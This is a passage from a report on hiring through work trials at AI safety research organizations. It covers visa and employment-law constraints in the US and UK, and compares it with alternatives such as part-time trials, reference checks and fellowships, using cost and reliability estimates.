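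Two large fees could make permanent hires much more expensive. The first is a $100,000 payment that President Trump imposed in September 2025, mainly for H-1B workers who are still abroad. Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) explains that it doesn't apply to people who change employer or move to an H-1B from another status inside the country. One judge upheld the payment, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), but another ruled on June 8, 2026 that it was an unlawful tax. An appeals court refused to suspend that ruling in July, Raymond (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*. Another judge blocked the payment in September, days after the administration had extended it for another year. The payment could return if the government wins its appeals.

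The second is a proposed fee of $103,265 on petitions that count against the cap, in DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026). The law firm Ogletree Deakins says the fee would not apply to nonprofit research organizations or to H-1B workers who change employers. If DHS adopts it, companies would first pay it on petitions filed in 2027.

Either fee would make a trial more valuable. In the earlier worked example, a poor hire who left after three months cost $66,500, including a new hiring round. If the organization had also paid $100,000 to bring that person from abroad, the loss would have been $166,500, which would justify a trial even at the $90,000 threshold. But finalists abroad are also the hardest to invite for an in-person trial, so the organization would have to run the trial remotely or rely on other evidence.

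### The United Kingdom

In Britain, too, a visitor can come to an interview or a meeting but can't work for a British organization, paid or unpaid. Visitors may accept payment for a few kinds of expert engagement, such as an invited lecture, but an ordinary work trial doesn't qualify. They must arrange the engagement beforehand and complete it within 30 days of arriving.

Most foreign students on degree courses can work up to 20 hours a week in term and full time in vacations, so a two-week trial has to fall in a vacation. For master's students, the summer often counts as term because they are writing a dissertation. The organization must hire the student as an employee, because students can't be self-employed. Students also can't fill a permanent full-time vacancy while they are still studying. After graduating, many move to the Graduate route, which lets them work for nearly anyone.

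A Skilled Worker visa is similar to an H-1B, but there is no lottery. The employer needs a sponsor licence, a real vacancy at a sufficient salary, and a certificate for the particular worker. Decisions usually take about three weeks for people applying from abroad and eight for those already in the country. Someone who is already a Skilled Worker can do up to 20 hours a week for another employer in an eligible occupation without a new visa, as long as the sponsored job continues. A candidate could therefore do two full-time weeks of trial work (80 hours) over four weeks, but would be working evenings and weekends on top of a job.

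Unpaid trials are risky for British employers too. Under government guidance, a candidate whose trial lasts more than one day is likely to be entitled to the minimum wage in all but very exceptional cases.

### Employee or contractor

Visa rules still apply when an organization pays a finalist as an independent contractor, which many would like to do to avoid putting her on the payroll for two weeks. A finalist without permission to work can't work as a contractor, and an organization that knowingly hires her as one breaks the law.

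Even for Ines, who needs no visa, California makes it difficult. Under section 2775 of the Labor Code, the organization has to prove all three parts of what lawyers call the ABC test:

- A: the worker is free from the organization's control and direction, both in the contract and in practice;
- B: the work is outside the usual course of the organization's business;
- C: the worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

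Ines would probably fail all three parts. Her supervisor chose her research question, and she attends check-ins, works in the team's code and uses its computing budget. She does safety research for an organization whose business is safety research, and she has no business of her own. Ruth, the freelance programmer, would satisfy part C and might satisfy part A if she set her own hours and methods, but she would still fail part B.

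California exempts some professions and some dealings between businesses from its usual test of employment, and applies an older test that gives most weight to the hirer's control over the work. A freelance programmer who negotiates her own rate and works from her own office might qualify for an exemption. A two-week trial alongside staff in a Berkeley office would be hard to exempt, because the features that make it informative also make the finalist look like an employee.

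The test applies to work done in California. If Ruth did the trial from Chicago, Illinois law would usually determine her status, and a finalist in Toronto would come under Canadian rules. An organization that uses one contractor agreement for every finalist is therefore likely to misclassify some of them. In California, deliberately misclassifying a worker carries a civil penalty of $5,000 to $15,000 for each violation, and more if the employer does it routinely.

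### Wages, insurance and ownership

The minimum wage is rarely a problem for a paid trial. Berkeley's was $19.18 an hour from July 2025 and goes up every July, while a salary of $155,000 a year is about $75 an hour. Overtime is easier to overlook. Linear and Ines's organization both pay candidates a daily rate. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held in *Helix Energy Solutions v. Hewitt* that an oil worker on a daily rate was owed overtime even though he earned over $200,000 a year. Unless another exemption applies (California has one for well-paid programmers), a finalist who works 60 hours in a week at $75 an hour is owed $5,250 rather than $4,500.

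California also requires employers to pay final wages promptly. In *Smith v. Superior Court* (2006), a woman had worked for L'Oréal for one day as a hair model and waited more than two months for her $500. The state's highest court held that finishing the job counted as a discharge, so L'Oréal owed her the money immediately. Ines's last wages are therefore due on the second Friday. If her organization wilfully waited to pay her with next month's invoices, it could owe an extra day's pay for each day of delay, up to 30 days. At $596 a day, the maximum is about $17,900, three times what she earned in the trial.

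Employees must have workers' compensation insurance, which covers injuries at work, from their first day. Federal law doesn't require an employer to provide health insurance for a two-week trial, though going without it would matter much more to a finalist in a three-month trial like Open Philanthropy's.

Ownership of the results also depends on whether the finalist is an employee or a contractor. An employer normally owns the copyright in code that an employee writes as part of the job, while a contractor keeps it unless she signs it over. To own a patent, the organization needs a written assignment in either case. Some organizations try to secure copyright by calling a contractor's output "work made for hire", but in California that phrase can make the organization her employer for the purposes of workers' compensation and unemployment insurance. None of these agreements can override a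 claim by the finalist's current employer.

For a trial in a Berkeley office, the simplest arrangement is usually to hire the finalist as a temporary employee with a fixed end date, pay her through payroll, and have her assign the rights to her results in writing. When inviting her to the trial, the recruiter should ask whether she has permission to work in the US, because a visa petition can take three weeks to prepare and can't wait until she arrives.

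## Other ways to get the same information

A safety organization can probably learn much of what a two-week full-time trial shows from about 40 hours of paid part-time work, or from a long talk with one of the finalist's former supervisors. Both cost less than a full-time trial, and neither requires the finalist to leave a job. Kaplan-Moss's series on work sample tests describes a trade-off between how well a test predicts performance and how many good candidates can take it. The designs in this section involve the same trade-off.

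Many employers outside the safety field are adding trials. Fortune's *The unpaid 'work trial' is the new job-market tax on candidates* (2026) attributes this to the large number of AI-polished CVs and cover letters they receive. Hoodline's *San Francisco Startups Make Job Hopefuls Work a Week for a Shot* (2026) reports that week-long trials in the office are now common among young San Francisco companies.

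### Evenings and weekends at Automattic

Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, has staff working remotely from over 90 countries. It has run part-time trials for more than a decade and hires nobody without one. Harvard Business Review's *The CEO of Automattic on Holding “Auditions” to Build a Strong Team* (2014) gives the original length as three to eight weeks. In a passage quoted by Energy Central, the chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, explained that most candidates worked 10 to 20 hours a week, at night or at weekends, and that a few took a week's holiday to concentrate on the trial. At 10 to 20 hours a week, a trial took 30 to 160 hours in total.

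Automattic has shortened its trial for developers. In September 2021, its *How We Hire Developers* allowed about 40 hours over two to eight weeks. Automattic now plans 15 to 35 hours over the same period, and accepts people who can work only three hours a day, a couple of days a week. Across all its jobs, it sets a range of 5 to 40 hours.

A little over a third of Automattic's trials ended in a hire in the years with available figures. In *Inside Automattic’s remote hiring process*, Dave Martin (2015) reported that over about 18 months of hiring for design and growth jobs, he read 251 CVs, interviewed 63 people, gave 41 of them a trial and hired 14, or 34% of those given a trial. Mullenweg, in *Job auditions secret to successful hires*, put the figure for the whole company at about 40%.

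Martin offered trials only to people he was fairly confident would reach the final interview, yet 26 of the 41 didn't. The trials may have exposed weaknesses that his interviews, held entirely by text message, had missed. But some candidates may have dropped out, and others may have done poor work because they did it late at night after a day at another job.

Both men also cite low turnover, which is weaker evidence than it looks. None of Martin's 14 hires had left, but he had hired them all within the previous 18 months. Mullenweg counted about 10 departures and 25 to 30 dismissals in eight years, at a company that had 225 staff and had hired more than 100 people in 2013. So roughly one in ten of the people who had ever worked there were dismissed as a poor fit, although some of them may have joined before trials began.

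Automattic pays little for trials. It has offered $25 an hour since at least 2013, and its *What to Expect During a Trial* gives the same rate for every job today. *Getting hired at Automattic* (Jones, 2020), an account by an engineer who passed, calls this clearly low for a web developer in the United States. A 40-hour trial costs $1,000 at that rate, or $2,500 per hire if 40% of candidates pass. A safety organization paying the $75 an hour used in earlier examples would spend $3,000 per trial and $7,500 per hire, still far below the $24,500 in the four-week example. These figures exclude staff time, which Automattic doesn't publish.

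### What part-time work shows, and to whom it is open

Part-time work suits some research well. If Ines spread her 40 hours over a month, she could start an experiment at ten in the evening and read the results the next day. She would have more nights for long runs than in a single full-time week, and more time to notice that her graph looked odd. Her supervisor would see how she handled a dead end, while paying for only 40 hours instead of four full weeks.

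The supervisor would see less of how she works with people. Martin's candidates communicated with him through a private blog, which closely resembled the job because Automattic's staff also work that way. A designer who passed a trial wrote in an article for Automattic (2026) that they had expected the company to judge their mock-ups, but found that their written reasoning mattered more. A safety team whose members spend the day at a whiteboard would learn less from a written record. But when AI agents produce most of the code, a supervisor needs a written account of each decision.

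Automattic has also moved away from live projects. Mullenweg told Lenny that giving candidates the real code "lacked consistency and was hard to scale", so many engineering candidates now work on a smaller, separate copy. This makes candidates easier to compare and reduces disputes over who owns the result. It also removes one of the four features of a work trial, so the exercise is closer to a long work test with a colleague available. Practice seems to vary, since the company's current description of its trials mentions real work again.

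Of the three finalists in the earlier example, Divya gains most. She can keep her salary, her insurance and her fifteen days of leave. Her employer might still have a claim to her results, even if she does the trial work in the evening. Ruth could do the trial in place of some client work, while her children are at school or in childcare. She earns about $37.50 an hour from clients, so she would earn $500 less for 40 hours at Automattic's rate.

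Owen, who has no job, might prefer a full-time trial. In 2024 Automattic's average time from first contact to offer was over 70 days. Earning $1,000 from a trial over that time is little help to someone with rent to pay. An organization should therefore let him complete the trial hours in a week if he wants to, and decide quickly afterward.

Cate Huston, who led Automattic's mobile team, reported that the share of women rose at every step of its hiring process, and that women made up 31% of the 16 people it hired between late 2017 and the end of 2018. The part-time trial evidently didn't drive most of them away. But Huston had also rewritten the job advertisements and standardized the code tests, and she points out that a company knows nothing about people who read its advertisement and decide not to apply.

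Automattic later studied what experienced women engineers look for when they change jobs. *Trust, Growth, Inclusion* (McCarthy, 2019) drew on hour-long interviews with 14 experienced engineers, from a study aimed at women and non-binary people, and a survey of 24 more. Participants wanted to know every step of the hiring process before they applied because they had commitments outside work. One complained about an interviewer who wanted three hours of her time, "which is kind of a lot". Automattic responded by publishing its hiring process in detail. The participants were volunteers and the study didn't compare trial formats, so it can't show whether 40 hours in the evenings deters fewer people than two weeks in an office.

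### Gumroad's contracts

Gumroad's four-to-six-week contracts are also part-time, at 10 to 20 hours a week, and pay the same $150 to $200 an hour that engineers would earn after joining. Its founder told Lenny that only 20% to 30% of candidates pass. They are therefore on trial, although he describes them as hired from the start, and they shouldn't resign from a job they already have.

Each contract costs between $6,000 (40 hours at $150) and $24,000 (120 hours at $200). If a quarter of candidates pass, the contracts cost $24,000 to $96,000 per hire, though Gumroad gets some of that back in the small fixes and features it ships.

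### Fewer days, or days at home

Two or three days on site use little of Divya's leave, and Ruth could probably arrange childcare for that long. Employers can reduce the burden further. PostHog's trial usually takes one day and sometimes three, and the company will split a day into two halves. Linear lets candidates with little holiday do a trial from Friday to Monday, so they work four days but use only two days of leave. Entrepreneur's *This Startup CEO Conducts Job Interviews on Sundays* describes a company called Crosby that goes further by interviewing on Sundays, which candidates apparently find a relief.

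A shorter trial is less accurate. If one week has a reliability of 0.30, as in the earlier example, three days have a reliability of about 0.20, even before allowing for time spent learning the job. PostHog shortened its trials from a week or more partly because it had become better at hiring, an advantage a new organization can't count on having.

Remote work avoids travel, childcare in another city and, if the finalist stays abroad, American visa rules. It makes supervision harder, as the Effective Altruism Foundation found with its one remote finalist. The foundation excused that person from coming to Berlin only because it already had a good idea of how they would fit in. A supervisor could compensate for the distance with a short daily call, which takes perhaps two hours a week.

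PostHog offers to donate the payment to charity when a candidate can't accept it. That may help someone whose employer forbids outside income, but not a business visitor to the United States, who isn't allowed to do the work no matter who gets the money.

### Stopping early

PostHog's chief executive advises companies that run one- or two-week trials to warn candidates that the company may end the trial after a few days if it clearly isn't working. Ending a trial early saves money, but it means judging the candidate on the first few days, which are the least reliable part of the trial.

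If an organization gives ten finalists a four-week trial at $13,500 each and stops the three with the lowest scores after one week, it saves about $30,400 of the $135,000. If the first-week scores have a reliability of 0.30, stopping the bottom 30% would remove about half of the finalists whose ability is one standard deviation below average and 10% of those one standard deviation above. This is a reasonable tradeoff for most organizations, and a better one if they ignore mistakes finalists make because they don't yet know the code.

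The finalist risks less if the first stage comes before she has to resign. Divya can use a day of leave for Palisade's paid trial day and lose very little if either side stops there. If she had already resigned to do a month-long trial, an early exit would leave her unemployed three weeks sooner. An organization should keep the first stage short enough to fit into leave, and offer severance or a firm job to anyone who has to resign for the second stage.

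Some employers want the time commitment to put people off. Auth0, a software company, used to give candidates a week to finish an exercise, which its co-founder called "a good filter" for commitment. After Okta bought the company, its engineering managers concluded that the exercise was keeping good people from applying. They replaced it with a 90-minute test, accepting that they would learn less about each candidate. Huston argues that a process which makes people prove they want the job favours those "for whom failure is safer", so Owen may look more committed than Divya only because he has less to lose.

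### References and past work

Good references can provide what a short trial lacks, which is evidence of how someone works when nobody is deciding whether to hire them. The Effective Altruism Foundation wrote that references "can mimic a longer trial" and found them very cost-effective. Its callers asked:

- what project the referee and candidate had worked on together;
- what the candidate struggled with;
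- how the referee would rate their performance from 1 to 10, and why;
- whether the candidate was among the best 5% of people the referee had worked with there;
- whether the referee would have any concerns about hiring them.

Three such calls, with notes, might take three or four hours of staff time, compared with the 34 hours estimated earlier for a four-week trial. The North Carolina study of PhD students also found that referees' ratings, unlike interview scores, were related to later publications.

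None of the foundation's reference checks decided the outcome, but Generally Intelligent contacts references after its two-day trial and has withheld offers because of what they said. The difference may be due to the candidates, how frank the referees were, or both. The foundation praised people in the effective altruism community for discussing weaknesses openly, but a former manager at a large company may be allowed to confirm only job titles and dates.

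Employers disagree about when to call references. A commenter on the foundation's post had decided against applying for some jobs because the employers asked for references early, and thought they should wait until they were ready to make an offer. Another commenter, who was used to academic hiring, didn't mind. The foundation was inclined to call just before inviting someone to a trial. This seems the best time, since only a few finalists have to provide references, and the supervisor can use the trial to look into any doubts a referee raises. Candidates shouldn't have to name a current employer at that point. Divya could suggest a colleague who has since left the company.

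References favour people who have worked with someone the organization already trusts. An organization can limit this by asking every referee the same questions about specific events and giving no extra credit for a famous referee.

Past research has a similar strength and bias. A finished project shows that someone can keep going for months, as Hobbhahn argued, but Divya's employer doesn't publish her work and Ruth has few free evenings to work on one. An organization would learn more from an hour going through a project with its author, including the abandoned experiments, than from the finished paper. Divya could describe how she works without revealing her projects.

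Interviews can also come closer to joint work. In one of Generally Intelligent's interviews, a candidate and a senior staff member spend 90 minutes on a problem that neither has seen. Huston, who had conducted about 36 technical interviews in one year, changes the requirements partway through to see how the candidate responds to new information. Both methods test how a candidate takes feedback, but they don't show whether the candidate finishes things.

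Offering the job immediately, with a probation period, gives the organization more evidence than any trial, but a bad hire becomes a serious problem if the employer is slow to dismiss people. This option suits a finalist who would have to resign for a trial anyway. With good references and a few days of joint work, an organization could hire someone like Divya this way without asking her to give up her job for only a chance of another.

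### Fellowships

A research fellowship lets an organization work with someone for months before deciding whether to hire them, and it trains the fellow. MATS fellows spend about three months with a mentor, and Anthropic's fellows spend four. Over 40% of Anthropic's past fellows received a full-time offer, close to the share of Automattic's candidates who got a job after a part-time trial. Fellows commit far more time than trial candidates for similar odds, but even those who get no offer leave with research experience and a supervisor who can vouch for them.

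Fellowships may not show everything a trial would. The Redwood Research stream at MATS looks for people who run experiments quickly, reason well with numbers and write or speak thoughtfully about AI safety. Its mentors can see how a fellow carries out a project and when the fellow gives up on an idea, but because they usually assign the projects, they learn less about whether the fellow would have chosen a good question.

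Fellowship programmes also have to choose their fellows. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor who studies the inner workings of AI models, chooses his scholars using a research phase of several weeks. This is effectively a work trial, but it leads to a place in a training programme, with any job still months away. Candidates who can't spare those weeks drop out before an employer sees them.

So fellowships mostly move the barrier to an earlier stage. Divya would have to resign or get unpaid leave, giving up about $66,700 in salary over four months in exchange for a stipend. Stipends can be modest, such as MIRI's $1,200 a week. Ruth couldn't join the Redwood stream without moving to the San Francisco Bay Area for the programme. Owen could do either fellowship and would probably learn a great deal.

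Fellowships have one advantage for people with jobs. Two-week trials at five organizations would take 50 days of leave, whereas a fellow takes one long absence and can show the results to all five. This only works if the other organizations accept a mentor's judgement in place of their own trial. If they come to hire mainly from fellowships, an experienced engineer who can't take four months off will find it harder to get hired, so they should continue to let people apply directly.

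### Comparing finalists who took different routes

Flexible trial lengths make candidates harder to compare. If Divya comes for three days and Owen stays for four weeks, the team will know much less about Divya than about Owen.

In the earlier example, a week's score has a reliability of 0.30. Suppose one standard deviation of real ability is 10 points, and the organization wants to hire anyone whose estimated ability is at least 5 points above the average finalist's. Luck makes up more of a three-day score than of a four-week score, so a careful team would require a score about 24 points above average from someone it saw for three days, but only 8 points above average from someone it saw for four weeks. A less careful team might require 8 points from both.

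| Chance of an offer | After three days | After four weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Team allows for luck** | | |
| Strong finalist (10 points above average) | 23% | 61% |
| Average finalist | 11% | 15% |
| **Team asks everyone for 8 points** | | |
| Strong finalist | 54% | 61% |
| Average finalist | 34% | 15% |

The careful team turns away most strong people who could come for only three days. The other team gives them nearly the same chance as strong people who stayed for four weeks, but it also hires many average people who got lucky in their three days. No hiring bar avoids both problems, because a team learns less about a candidate in three days than in four weeks.

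The careful team can also learn more about Divya without a longer trial, for example from her references. If they were as informative as another three weeks of trial, and their errors were independent of the trial's, her chance of an offer from the team would rise from 23% to about 59%. Nobody has measured how many weeks of trial a reference can replace, but any good evidence that doesn't use up her leave would help in the same way.

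The organization can also make the routes more alike. Every finalist could start with the same three-day project, judged by the same criteria, and the team could compare them only on that project. It would use Owen's remaining weeks only to answer questions written beforehand, and would ask Divya's references the same questions about her. Employee Benefit News' *Hiring managers use work trials as AI resumes make interviews harder* quotes an adviser who says the employers who use trials best have a clear scorecard for each job. A scorecard helps most here if assessors can mark an item "not seen", because they may otherwise treat a blank as a weakness.

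The team should consider how many hours candidates spend on a task, as well as how many days they have to do it. 37signals, a software company, gives candidates a week for a design task and asks how long they spent on it. Its chief executive would rather hire someone who did a fairly good job in six hours than someone who did slightly better in sixteen. Candidates may understate their hours, so a fixed limit on hours is safer when a difference in time spent would decide the outcome.

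Finally, the organization should record which route each finalist took and how often each route led to an offer. If the short route rarely leads to an offer, it isn't much use to the people who take it.

### The designs side by side

The pay figures in this table are based on a salary of $155,000 a year and exclude computing and travel costs. For probation, the table uses the earlier estimate of the cost of a poor hire who leaves after three months.

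| Design | Shows best | Shows poorly | Rough cost to the organization | Who may still be shut out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four weeks, full time | Response to setbacks; teamwork | Work in a secure job | $13,500 with supervision | Most people with jobs; parents who live elsewhere |
| 40 hours, part time | Independent work; written reasoning | Teamwork in person | $3,000 and a lead's time | People with no free evenings; people who need income quickly |
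| Remote trial | Output; written communication | Informal teamwork | Same pay, more supervision | People without a quiet place to work |
| Two or three days on site | Basic skill; response to feedback | Dead ends; persistence | $1,200 to $1,800 and staff time | Visitors without permission to work |
| One week, then three more | Clear mismatches, early | Slow starters | $3,400 or $13,500 | People who must resign for the second stage |
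| Reference calls | Everyday habits over months | Fit with the new team | Three or four hours | People without a frank former colleague |
| Past research | Finishing long projects | Who did what | An hour or two | People whose employers don't publish |
| Offer with probation | Work over several months | Nothing before the hire | About $42,500 for a poor hire | People who can't risk leaving a secure job |
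| Fellowship | Growth under supervision | Choice of problem, if the mentor assigns it | Months of stipend and mentoring | People who can't leave a job or move for months |
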